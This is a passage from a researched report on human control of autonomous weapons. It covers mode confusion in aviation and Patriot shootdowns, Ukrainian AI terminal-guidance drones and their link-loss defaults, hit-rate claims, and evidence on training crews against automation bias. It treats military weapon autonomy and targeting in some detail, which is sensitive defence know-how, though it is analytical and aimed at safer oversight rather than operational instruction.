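Mode confusion occurs when someone believes an automatic system is in one mode while it is in another, so that an ordinary action has an unexpected effect. According to Hawley, this happened in the F/A-18 shootdown, when an order meant to prepare the launchers released a missile.

Aviation has the best-documented cases. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the crew had most likely wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and set "33" on the autopilot panel. The panel was in a different mode, in which "33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, several times too steep.

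A similar error occurred in Afghanistan in December 2001. A US air controller used a satellite navigation receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position, then changed the receiver's battery. According to *The Washington Post*, the receiver was designed to show its own position automatically after a restart. The controller passed on those coordinates instead of the target's, and the bomb killed three US soldiers and several Afghan allies.

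People can also leave part of an automatic system running when they think they have switched it off. In a 1994 simulator study, Nadine Sarter and David Woods asked 20 airline pilots to abandon a take-off while the automatic throttle was on. Most pulled the power back by hand without disconnecting the automatic throttle, which could then have increased the power again. A weapon crew would make a similar mistake if it cancelled an attack on one track but left on the mode that started the attack.

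A clear display of the mode helps, but designers can still choose the wrong colours. TFL-1, a guidance module for small Ukrainian drones, marks its three modes by colour, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), which relays reporting by *Le Monde*. Green means manual tracking, red means AI guidance, and blue means a second neural network for attacking vehicles. About one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green, so these colours would be a poor choice if the display gave no other cue.

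### Switching off in the middle of an attack

Leaving autonomous mode during a raid can be more dangerous than staying in it. Suppose the system on the ship facing six missiles has destroyed three, and the remaining three tracks are 30 seconds away. One of them looks like a friendly aircraft, so the operator switches to manual. At 20 seconds per track, the operator has time to deal with only one, and if that is the doubtful track, both real missiles get through. If the operator had stopped only the attack on the doubtful track, the system could have kept shooting at the others.

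Missiles already in the air are a separate problem. Some need guidance from the ship or battery for much of their flight. If the crew cuts off that guidance, the missile may destroy itself or continue unguided, depending on its design. A missile with its own seeker may home in on something else, as Hawley believes the PAC-3 did when it hit Lieutenant White's jet. Crews need to know in advance how their missiles will behave.

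A crew can avoid part of the danger by switching out of autonomous mode between raids, when nothing is in the air and people have time to take over. This doesn't help with an error that appears only after the attack has started.

### Radar-seeking munitions

The Harpy has no link to its crew, so they cannot take control back after launch. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, it can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. People control it only by choosing the search area, the launch time and the kinds of radar it may attack.

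Software can recognise radar signals more easily than a truck or a soldier because the signals are fairly distinctive. But a signal doesn't establish who owns the radar. Russia and Ukraine both operate air defence radars of Soviet design, so restricting a munition to one type of radar wouldn't reliably protect its own side. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 hit its radar with a missile that homes on radar signals, and both the missile and the radar were American. The seeker also can't detect what is next to the antenna.

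Military officers have sometimes been unwilling to accept these risks. In the 1980s the US Navy introduced a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew beyond the horizon and searched for enemy ships. Scharre reports that officers were reluctant to fire it without knowing that a valid target was there, and the Navy retired it without using it in combat. Crews need good information before they launch a missile they cannot recall, but having that information reduces their need for a missile that searches.

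### Drones that finish the attack alone

Ukraine faces the same problem for a different reason. Its pilots steer small attack drones, known as first-person view (FPV) drones, by radio, using the picture from an onboard camera. Russian jamming tends to cut the link just before impact. Terminal guidance addresses this by having software on the drone steer the last stretch.

УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a summary of *Business Insider* reporting, describes the usual sequence. A person finds and chooses the target, then marks it for the drone's camera and software. The drone follows the target as it moves and keeps going if the link fails. The drone's own movement can also break the link. The Hornet communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive sometimes turns the antenna away from the satellite. The operator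 may then lose contact in the seconds when an abort would matter most.

According to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*, the operator of a 2026 drone with the TFL-1 module can lock onto a target from up to a kilometre away and change the aim point until the link is lost. *Le Monde* reported in 2025 that the module handled the last 400 to 500 metres. At an assumed 100 kilometres per hour, the drone covers that distance in 14 to 18 seconds and a full kilometre in 36. Locking on from farther away gives the operator more time to reconsider while the link works, but it also means the drone flies unsupervised for longer if the link fails.

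The Department of Defense classes a weapon that homes in on a target chosen by an operator as semi-autonomous. This classification depends on who picks the target, not on whether anyone can stop the attack. A drone locked onto its operator's chosen target is therefore not in an autonomous mode, even if its link is down and it can no more be recalled than a Harpy.

Use of terminal guidance has grown quickly. Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in the three months to September, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

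Accounts differ on whether a person chooses the Hornet's target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told *Business Insider* that all systems now in the field have a human in the loop "to a significant degree". But a weapons expert at Janes, quoted by the BBC, says Ukraine can launch Hornets towards "a rough target area" over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto what they find (Teslova, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, 2026). George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, says the Hornet can select its own target (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, 2026).

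Both descriptions could be true if crews mark the target when the satellite link works and rely on the software when it doesn't. The phrase "AI guidance and targeting" could describe either method, so we can't tell from the 10,000 launches how often the software chose the target. The capability seems to have advanced since mid-2025, when the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that such drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets.

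### Attacks that nobody could stop

The July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia provides stronger evidence of software choosing targets. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports Ukraine's finding that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks was to pick the exact target. The drone never reached the station because it failed to get round a nearby building. Kramer (2026) reported for *The New York Times* that it crashed into a wall and exploded.

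Investigators thought the drone was operating autonomously partly because it had no control antenna. But a drone can fly a fixed route without one, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI* points out, so the missing antenna alone proves little. The data they read from a computing module are better evidence, because they included images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of its kind.

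On this account, the immediate cause of the three deaths was poor steering, not a wrong choice of target. A pilot with a working link might have flown around the building or put the drone down somewhere empty. So people can die for lack of a link even when the software recognises its targets perfectly.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report of an earlier case, a single test in 2024 described by the drones' Ukrainian manufacturer. According to the company, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. Particle News' *Ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test* (2026) adds that there was no live video and that later reconnaissance revealed the deaths. Without video, the company can't show what the drones identified the soldiers as, or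 whether they passed over anyone else. The same article says official Ukrainian doctrine bans fully autonomous targeting in the final stage.

### Claims about hit rates

Ukraine has little reason to publish careful trials during a war, so most figures come from units, manufacturers and analysts. Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study put the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for manually piloted drones and 70 to 80 percent for those with autonomous guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) reports her findings as a three- to fourfold improvement. In *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1, and its partner Ukrainian Armor claim a two- to fourfold increase in effectiveness for another drone.

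| Claim | Who makes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All of the first 10 launches hit | A Ukrainian unit that tried TFL-1 | Tests, reported in November 2025 |
| About half of 20 launches succeeded | A pilot in the Nemesis brigade, which bought 100 modules | First combat results, reported in November 2025 |
| 3 to 4 times as likely to hit | Bondar | Research on Ukrainian drones, March 2025 |
| 2 to 4 times more effective | The manufacturers | Their own estimates, 2026, with no published method |

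The two TFL-1 units' results are too few to support firm conclusions. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten hits out of ten is consistent with a true hit rate of about 70 to 100 percent, and ten out of twenty with a rate of about 27 to 73 percent. The lower result comes from combat, so it is the better guide to combat performance.

The multipliers depend heavily on the amount of jamming. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits 60 percent of the time, an unguided drone that loses its link always misses, and guidance restores the 60 percent rate. If jamming cuts the link on 70 percent of flights, the unguided rate is 18 percent and guidance makes the drone 3.3 times as successful. If jamming cuts it on 20 percent of flights, the unguided rate is 48 percent and guidance makes the drone only 1.25 times as successful. A manufacturer could truthfully report either figure for the same module.

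Pilots also disagree about how well AI targeting works. One told Reuters that he had hit what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away and that there was "absolutely no way" he could have done so without the guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. Another told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that performs badly against a vehicle on uneven ground. The makers of TFL-1 say it can follow a target moving at 80 kilometres per hour, but following a vehicle at a steady speed on a road is easier than following one over uneven ground.

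None of these figures measures how often drones strike the wrong object. A drone that loses its tank behind some trees and locks onto a tractor would be recorded as a miss, if it were recorded at all. A commander may be able to use the published rates to decide how many drones to send, but not to judge the danger to anyone nearby.

### Decisions that move to before launch

When nobody can stop an attack after launch, people have to make the remaining decisions earlier and with older information. The legal duty to cancel an unlawful attack then has little practical effect, so the checks before launch matter more.

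| Decision | With a working link | With no way to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right target? | The operator can look again during the approach | The operator or planner must be sure at lock or launch |
| Who is nearby? | The operator can abort if someone appears | The planner must judge who could arrive before impact |
| What if the target has gone? | The operator chooses another or ends the mission | The planner sets a rule for it, or the weapon attacks what it finds |
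| Where may it fly and crash? | The operator can steer away from buildings | The planner picks a route where a failure would do little harm |
| When does it end? | The operator recalls it | A timer, a boundary or an empty fuel tank ends it |

How far ahead someone has to predict depends on how long the weapon is on its own. An FPV pilot who loses the link 400 metres out has just seen the target and has to predict the next 15 seconds or so. A Hornet sent 150 kilometres at its cruising speed of 100 to 120 kilometres per hour arrives after 75 to 90 minutes. If the link failed early in the flight, the planner would have had to predict the traffic on a road more than an hour ahead.

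Experts interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) see a danger in such long flights, and one warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary, for instance to guide the weapon to the target area before they lose contact with it.

Drawing a boundary on a map is another way to build human judgement into the weapon in advance. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself, relying on a human-drawn map. A map can keep a drone away from a village if the drone can locate itself accurately, but it can't stop villagers from entering the permitted area.

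### Continue, return or abort

A weapon also needs a default behaviour for when its link fails. The Department of Defense requires designers to guard against failures including jamming and degraded communications, but its directive has no separate rule on what a weapon should do when they occur.

| Default | Example or typical use | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | FPV drones with a locked target | Jamming doesn't save the target | Nobody can correct a mistake |
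| Return | Reconnaissance drones | The crew keeps the aircraft and may regain control | An armed drone flies back over its own side, and may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Abort | A munition that ditches or destroys itself | The attack ends | The enemy can defeat the weapon with a jammer, and the wreck falls somewhere |

ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news site, reports that the Leleka, a reconnaissance drone, turned for home by default when jamming cut its control link. Once it had left the jammed zone, its pilots sent it to the next target. Turning back has little downside for an aircraft that carries only a camera. A returning drone also has to find its way, which is difficult if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation too. Ukraine's defence ministry says that some of its drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How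 Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The same technique could bring a weapon home as well as take it to its target.

The default also determines what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. If it attacks unless it receives an order to stop, it will go ahead when a jammer blocks that order. Requiring a continuous signal from the operator would make a jammed drone call off its attack, but a Hornet whose dive interrupts its satellite link might then cancel many attacks that its operator wanted.

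The sensible default for a drone that loses its link can therefore change during the flight. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each minute that something makes the attack wrong. The risk is about 0.25 percent over the last 15 seconds, but 55 percent over an 80-minute flight. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a lost opportunity, continuing is justified only while the risk stays below about 5 percent, or for roughly five minutes. These numbers are invented, and a busy street changes faster than an empty field, but the example supports a rule under which a drone without a link turns back if it is still far away and continues only if an operator recently confirmed the target.

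In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks in Operation Spider's Web. It said that some drones lost their signal, followed their planned routes using AI and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Letting the drones continue without a link was easier to defend there than it would be on a public road, because a civilian vehicle is unlikely to take the place of a bomber parked on a military airfield.

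Another way to deal with jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the thin cable behind it and sends no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can steer away until the last moment, although the time budget still applies. The head of The Fourth Law, which sells autonomous guidance, says that a shortage of fibre is now pushing units towards it. He describes it as cheaper and longer-ranged. If he is right about the shortage, some crews will lose the ability to call off an attack because of a supply problem rather than a deliberate decision.

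## What training teaches and how well it works

Before the 2003 war, the US Army taught Patriot crews mostly through drills, in which they repeated a fixed series of steps until they were fast and made no mistakes. Drills suit a job like setting up the battery, where the order of the steps never changes, but not an air battle, where what the crew should do next depends on what it thinks each track is. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could pass the test for every separate task and still be "clueless" about the job as a whole. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

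The drills didn't teach crews to judge when the computer is wrong. Crews must sometimes doubt the computer to avoid shooting at a friendly aircraft that it has mislabeled, but if they doubt it every time, they will be too slow to stop a missile. They can't learn when to doubt it through exercises in which it is always right.

### What Hawley's team proposed

The team wanted crews to gain expertise through "deliberate practice", in which a coach chooses exercises that work on particular skills, watches the trainee closely and explains each mistake. Much of the unit training the team observed was closer to free play. Crews worked through a scenario with little supervision, so they had little chance to learn from it.

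The psychologist Donald Norman estimated that expertise in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time effort. Hawley and colleagues compared that figure with how long people trained for Patriot and for similar jobs in the mid-2000s.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer in the control van | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
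| Israeli Patriot officer in the control van | At least 31 months, including service in a unit |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft between airports | 28 to 40 months |

Eight months of training at 40 hours a week gives a trainee at most about 1,400 hours of practice. The enlisted operators got less because more than half of their initial course covered maintenance.

The 5,000-hour figure is a rule of thumb that wasn't derived from Patriot crews. A 2014 meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara and colleagues found that deliberate practice explained 26 percent of the differences in performance at games but less than 1 percent in professions. The Israeli officers also spent some of their time on general officer training. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers had found the right length of training, and they give no evidence that longer training led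 to fewer errors. They wanted the Army to study how long training should be instead of basing course length on administrative convenience.

More hours of training would help little if the exercises were poor. According to Hawley and colleagues, a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to tailor their actions to the exercise. Trainees also need to be allowed to fail, since they learn how a system works partly by making mistakes. Adding the accidents of 2003 to the exercises isn't enough, because crews might learn to spot those particular faults as a matter of routine and be no better prepared for a fault nobody has seen before.

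The team did not settle whether novices should start on a less automated system. Automation filters information before it reaches the operator, which can keep even an expert from finding the information needed for a decision. A novice who never sees the unfiltered data may not learn which patterns indicate an aircraft and which indicate a missile.

Selection and time in post also matter. The US aviation authority tested candidates' aptitude before training them as air traffic controllers, and Israel chose its Patriot officer candidates from the best sergeants. The US Army already had a model in its aviation branch, where warrant officers can remain expert pilots for their whole careers while other officers move on to staff jobs. Patriot units lacked this stability, and Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the Army's personnel system made it hard to keep people in one position long enough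 to become competent.

Longer training makes this problem worse unless people also stay longer in each posting. Suppose an operator needs 24 months to become proficient. If the Army moves that person after 30 months, the unit gets six months of proficient work, or 20 percent of the posting. If the posting lasts 48 months, the share rises to half.

Hawley's team had one chance to try its ideas, in a demonstration course it built with the Army's air defence school. The course used separate training consoles, new lessons and expert soldiers as coaches, and the team ran it with members of an operational Patriot unit. Hawley reports that the training worked well and that the soldiers responded positively, but he gives no figures. Units could afterwards acquire the extra consoles, but the Army did little to adopt the coaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

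Hawley reported some progress by 2017. Exercises included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to query the system about its classification of a track. But the Army had not made the training substantially longer, and crews still didn't stay in their jobs long enough to become truly proficient.

### Six skills and seven proposals

Drzymala and colleagues, whose interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers showed which problems worried them most, set out to define what a supervisor of automation needs to be good at. They reviewed the research, drew up a list of skills with the help of Army experts, and checked it against the interviews and nine observations of training and the reviews that followed. They named six skills:

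- **Crew resource management:** sharing out the work, communicating, and covering for one another.
- **Decision-making:** reaching a conclusion by deliberate thought, above all on whether to fire.
- **Interpretation:** working out what the data mean, such as whether a track moves like a missile.
- **Situational awareness:** keeping an accurate picture of the battle and of what will happen next.
- **System operation:** adjusting the system and knowing what each adjustment changes.
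- **Vigilance:** paying attention through a long watch and responding when something changes.

The soldiers gave 31 answers when asked which single skill would help most. Eight were about knowing the system and seven about critical or adaptive thinking. Many soldiers said they had largely taught themselves how the system works, often on deployment, when they had the time and the equipment. A soldier might know which setting to change after a particular message without knowing how the change affects the system's performance. Formal training still taught the system mainly as a set of procedures, 13 years after Hawley's team had objected to this.

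The researchers then made seven proposals:

1. Measure supervisory skills directly, with the same measures everywhere.
2. Teach operators why the system does something, as well as how to operate it.
3. Give trainees an early picture of how their crew fits into the wider chain of command.
4. Have crews discuss scenarios away from the console and trace the knock-on effects of each action.
5. Teach crews how to divide their work before their first exercise, so that they don't have to find out by trial and error.
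6. Teach which data and reports make up an accurate picture of the battle, and where they come from.
7. Train operators in each other's jobs before they deploy.

The first proposal fixes a weakness in how the Army judges crews. Evaluators often score the result, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and avoided hitting a friendly aircraft. But a crew that accepts every label without checking it gets a perfect score whenever the labels are right. To find out whether the crew checked the labels, an evaluator has to record what the crew looked at and whom it asked.

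None of the seven is aimed specifically at vigilance. The researchers explain that soldiers need long periods of monitoring to practise it, which they seldom get before they deploy. An exercise packed with targets teaches the opposite skill, dealing with too much at once.

The study doesn't show whether any of the proposals works, because the researchers didn't test them. They also took their list of problems from earlier research before they met the soldiers, so the interviews were better suited to ranking known problems than to finding new ones.

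### Which methods have evidence behind them

The most direct test of training against automation bias is an experiment that Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey published in 2008. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis. With so few participants, the experiment is better evidence about how much trained operators check than about how many wrong diagnoses they would accept.

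Experiments by Parasuraman's group give some support to practice with changing reliability. Participants who had this practice still monitored better in the final 20 minutes, after the computer had stopped catching faults. That suggests people keep the habit of checking for a while after conditions change, but 20 minutes is short compared with a deployment. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detect more failures when a system is less reliable, but still fewer than when they do the task by hand.

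Studies of pilots give better evidence on how well training prepares people for surprise. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded well to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but more slowly and less consistently to unexpected ones, so rote drills have this weakness in aviation too. In a 2018 experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave ten pilots varied and unpredictable practice and another ten the same kind of practice in a predictable form. The first group then coped better with a failure that neither group had practised.

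Warning people about automation bias helps with one kind of error. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, describes a flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who had learned about the bias, and whose instructors had urged them to verify, followed fewer wrong recommendations than a control group but were no better at noticing events that the computer failed to announce. A likely reason is that a recommendation reminds people to check it, but they get no reminder to look for an event the computer hasn't announced.

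Explaining why a system fails can lead people to trust it too much. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes lost trust in it, even when it was more reliable than they were. Those who were told why it might err trusted it more, even when that trust wasn't warranted. An explanation can make a fault seem under control. Trainers would do better to teach the specific conditions that produce errors, such as several radars operating close together, and what the crew should check when those conditions arise.

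Too many failures in training can also make crews trust the system too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* explains that people tend to expect automation to be perfect and then underestimate how reliable it is. After a week of catching deliberate errors, a crew may think the system is worse than it is and overrule it during a real raid. Trainers can guard against this by telling crews that the exercise contains more errors than real operations, and by giving them the best available estimate of the real error rate.

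Good evidence from outside weapon crews supports team training. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples in 2013 and found that debriefings, in which people discuss what they did and why, improved performance by about 25 percent on average. After the Vincennes shootdown, more than ten years of US Navy research led to the conclusion that Aegis crews needed training as teams and in adapting to ambiguous situations. Putting two people together isn't the same as training them as a team, and in the flight simulation on automation bias, pairs did no better than people working alone.

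Skills fade without practice. Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled the research in 1998 and found that the average loss grew from about 0.1 standard deviations within a day of training to about 1.4 after more than a year without use. Skills that were mainly mental faded faster than physical ones. Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern among 16 airline pilots in 2014. The pilots' manual handling had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual displays.

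Ordinary duty may not count as practice, because automation tends to make people cross-check less often, according to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. An operator can spend months at a console without having to overrule the system. None of this research shows how often weapon crews need refresher training. To find out, an armed force could retest different crews one, three and six months after training and schedule the refresher before scores fall below the standard.

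| Who took part | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot soldiers | Deliberate practice with expert coaches | Positive, with no published figures |
| 20 pilots | Varied and unpredictable practice | Better handling of a new failure |
| 24 laboratory participants | Meeting wrong diagnoses in training | More checking of later diagnoses |
| Students | A warning about automation bias | Fewer wrong recommendations followed, but no fewer missed events |
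| Teams and individuals in many fields | Debriefing | About 25 percent better performance |

The evidence on training is weakest for weapon operators. Pilots are probably the closest comparison, since they also supervise automation that rarely fails and have to act quickly when it does. But a pilot feels the aircraft move and usually knows something is wrong, while a weapon operator may see only a symbol that looks normal.

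### A syllabus and a test

A course based on this evidence would cover four things.

| Part | What trainees practise | What examiners record |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Judging whether a target, place or condition was part of the weapon's tests | Correct answers, including "nobody has tested this" |
| Activation | Deciding whether to switch the mode on, in cases where they should and cases where they shouldn't | Both kinds of wrong decision, and the reasons given |
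| Failures | Handling wrong labels, missing alerts and lost links, mixed with attacks that are sound | Failures caught and needless interventions |
| Disengagement | Stopping one attack, leaving the mode, and dealing with what is left | The slowest times as well as the average, and whether the crew knows which mode it is in |

In a fair number of the activation cases, the right answer should be to leave the mode off. If every exercise ends in a missile raid, trainees will learn that switching it on is always correct. The examiner should also ask for reasons, because a trainee who leaves the mode off out of general caution hasn't shown that they recognised, say, an airliner route on the map.

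The pass standard has to count both over-reliance on automation, which researchers call "misuse", and under-reliance, which they call "disuse" (*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*). Suppose a test contains 20 wrong attacks and 80 sound ones. A trainee who stopped all 100 would get full marks if the examiner counted only missed errors, and one who never intervened would get full marks if the examiner counted only needless stops. A standard might require the trainee to stop at least 18 of the 20 wrong attacks and no more than 8 of the 80 sound ones. Where many civilian aircraft fly, a commander might accept more needless stops in return for fewer missed errors.

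The number of failures in the test also matters, because luck plays a large part in the result of a short test. The table compares an operator who catches 80 percent of errors in the long run with one who catches 95 percent.

| Test | Chance that the 80 percent operator passes | Chance that the 95 percent operator passes |
|---|---|---|
| Catch all of 5 errors | 33 percent | 77 percent |
| Catch at least 18 of 20 errors | 21 percent | 92 percent |

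The longer test is less likely to fail the good operator and more likely to fail the weaker one, but retakes undo much of this. If the 80 percent operator takes the longer test three times without further training, they have a 50 percent chance of passing at least once. Operators who fail should therefore get more coaching before another attempt.

Even a good score overstates how well the operator will do on duty, because someone who knows that a fifth of the attacks are wrong will look hard at all of them. Airports partly solve this problem with screening machines that sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, so supervisors can see whether the screener notices. An air defence unit could do something similar with simulated tracks on a console that can't fire.

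Such checks have to be rare to be realistic, so results accumulate slowly. If each operator gets one check a week, a unit with 12 operators completes 20 checks in under two weeks, but a single operator needs 20 weeks. The unit can therefore soon learn how its crews do on average, but not which operator is weak. The checks also create a danger, because a crew that expects simulated tracks may mistake a real missile for one. Keeping the checks off any console that is defending a base removes most of that danger but makes them less like real duty.

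### What commanders need to learn

A commander doesn't have to be as quick at the console as an operator, but needs to know what an order will do in each mode. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, practising the order to ready the launchers in different modes would have safely shown its effect.

Commanders also have to interpret test results and remember that even an accurate weapon can raise mostly false alarms when missiles are rare. In a useful exercise, a commander would use the error rate and the expected air traffic to estimate what share of alarms will be real. Hawley and colleagues want both commanders and operators to learn the patterns in a system's errors, which requires developers to test the system until it fails and report the results honestly.

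The commander also has to judge the crew. Everyone in a control van may hold a valid certificate even if they have never worked together or have been awake for 20 hours. According to research cited by Hawley and colleagues, leaders do much to turn individuals into a team that can adapt. A leader who punishes every needless stop will teach the crew to stop less often, whatever they learned in training.

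Commanders should practise refusing requests to use the autonomous mode. In an exercise, a superior might press for it after civilian flights have filled the airspace. The examiner would assess whether the commander refuses or narrows the permission, and how clearly they explain the decision to headquarters and the crew.

### When the software changes

New software can make a crew's training out of date. Hawley's team learned this from Weapon Safe, the feature that required operators to approve each Patriot engagement. It was meant to strengthen human control, but it also changed how crews used the system, so they needed more training. After a later Patriot test, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, said the system's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

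A software update that makes a weapon more accurate can make its crew less effective. Suppose a crew has learned that the computer identifies helicopters reliably but often misidentifies jets descending to land. New software fixes the problem with jets but mislabels some helicopters. Total errors fall, but the crew keeps double-checking the jets and trusting the helicopter labels. In a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people took advice from a simulated AI system. When an update made the AI more accurate but changed which cases it got wrong, the people and the AI together could do worse than before.

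How much retraining a crew needs depends on what an update changes. A new colour or menu may need only a short session and a check that operators can still find the mode and the stop control. If the update changes how the software classifies targets, the crew should study new examples of its errors and repeat the failure test. If it changes when the weapon fires or what happens after an abort, the crew should also repeat the disengagement test, and its commander should practise the affected orders. Until they have done so, it is safer to keep the autonomous mode off or limit it to targets the update doesn't affect.

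Moving to a new region can require retraining even if the software stays the same. An air traffic controller who transfers to another centre starts on-the-job training again, though experienced controllers may finish it faster. A weapon that uses machine learning needs the same caution. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of Maven, a US military system that finds objects in images. Its developers trained it mainly on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until they added local satellite images.

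The group wants every military AI system to come with a "model card", a standard document listing the data behind it, the conditions in which it was tested, its known failures and the uses it should not be fielded for. Trainers could build much of a course from such a card. They would still have to turn its statements into practical exercises, since reading that accuracy falls in fog doesn't teach an operator to recognise when the fog is too thick.

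### What training cannot repair

Hawley became less hopeful about training. In 2006, his team set out how the Army could train people to supervise Patriot well. In 2017, he wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, and that reliable supervision of a complex automated system was in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". People find it very hard to stay alert for hours while nothing happens and then understand a crisis within seconds. Simulators also have limits, because the situations where a person most needs to intervene are the hardest to simulate.

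Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that "no amount of training or interface design" can make up for a decision window too short for human thought. It cites research on drivers and others working under time pressure as evidence that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they continue to gain understanding up to about seven. It bases its proposed five-second minimum on these estimates.

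In the earlier example of a diving munition, an operator who is watching the display needs 16 seconds to understand a change, decide and get the abort command through. Rehearsing a rule for when to abort until it is well learned cuts this to 6 seconds. If the window is 10 seconds, only the trained operator can stop the attack. Training is not enough if the window is 4 seconds, and only a different design or tighter limits before launch would help.

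Training can't make up for missing information. A crew trained to question a symbol still needs something to check it against, such as the track's speed or a radio link to headquarters. The battery that shot down the Tornado had almost no contact with headquarters. There is also no good evidence that a course can prevent boredom. Shorter watches and more staff are more promising remedies than a course in vigilance.

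Relying on training is risky even where it helps. A manufacturer that knows of a fault can describe it in the manual and leave crews to deal with it, which is cheaper than rewriting the software. When a crew then misses the fault under pressure, there will be a record that its members were taught about it, and they may get the blame.

Expertise has made a difference with the same equipment. In 2003, Alpha Battery's officers checked the flight data and spared the other F/A-18. They had more time than the battery that fired, so expertise may not explain the whole difference, but extra time only helps people who know what to look up. The licensed nuclear operators whom Jamieson and Skraaning studied also coped with failures under heavy automation. Hawley still lists a high level of expertise among his three requirements for using such systems prudently, along with accepting that they are fallible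 and changing how the military develops them.

Weapon Safe showed that better design doesn't remove the need for training. An operator who must approve each shot still has to know when to refuse. So a commander should treat training as a way to use the time and information the design provides, and keep the autonomous mode off when the design provides too little of either.

### What forces teach in 2025 and 2026

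In August 2025 the US Army started a three-week course at Fort Rucker, Alabama, on flying small attack drones, and in December it announced a new career path for officers who specialise in AI. Flying a drone by hand is nearly the opposite of supervising one that chooses its own targets, although a soldier who has flown one may have a better idea of what the camera can't show. An AI specialist can explain a system's errors to a commander, but may not be there when the crew has to decide.

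American officers are also calling for more training. In Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), Adam Ropelewski argues that the Army must prioritize training, leader development and AI literacy. He worries that leaders who rely too much on an algorithm's recommendations will lose the initiative the Army expects of them. The aim is sensible, but general AI literacy training won't teach a Patriot crew which tracks its software tends to mislabel.

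The detailed accounts of Patriot training by Hawley and by Drzymala and colleagues date from 2017 and 2019, so they can't show what crews learn today. Neither gives the pass mark for a crew, or how often crews in tests failed to notice a wrong label or stopped an attack that should have gone ahead. Drzymala's team also examined the Army's past evaluation data, but its 2019 paper doesn't discuss the results. The West Point experiment of May 2025 measured how often future officers followed wrong advice from an AI, but the cadets identified aircraft in a survey rather than operating a weapon.

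Armed forces have a good reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy could exploit a list of the errors that crews find hardest to catch. But an army could publish how many hours its crews practise, how long they stay in post and whether commanders have to take the test, without telling an enemy how to deceive the weapon.

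## What military rules and international texts require

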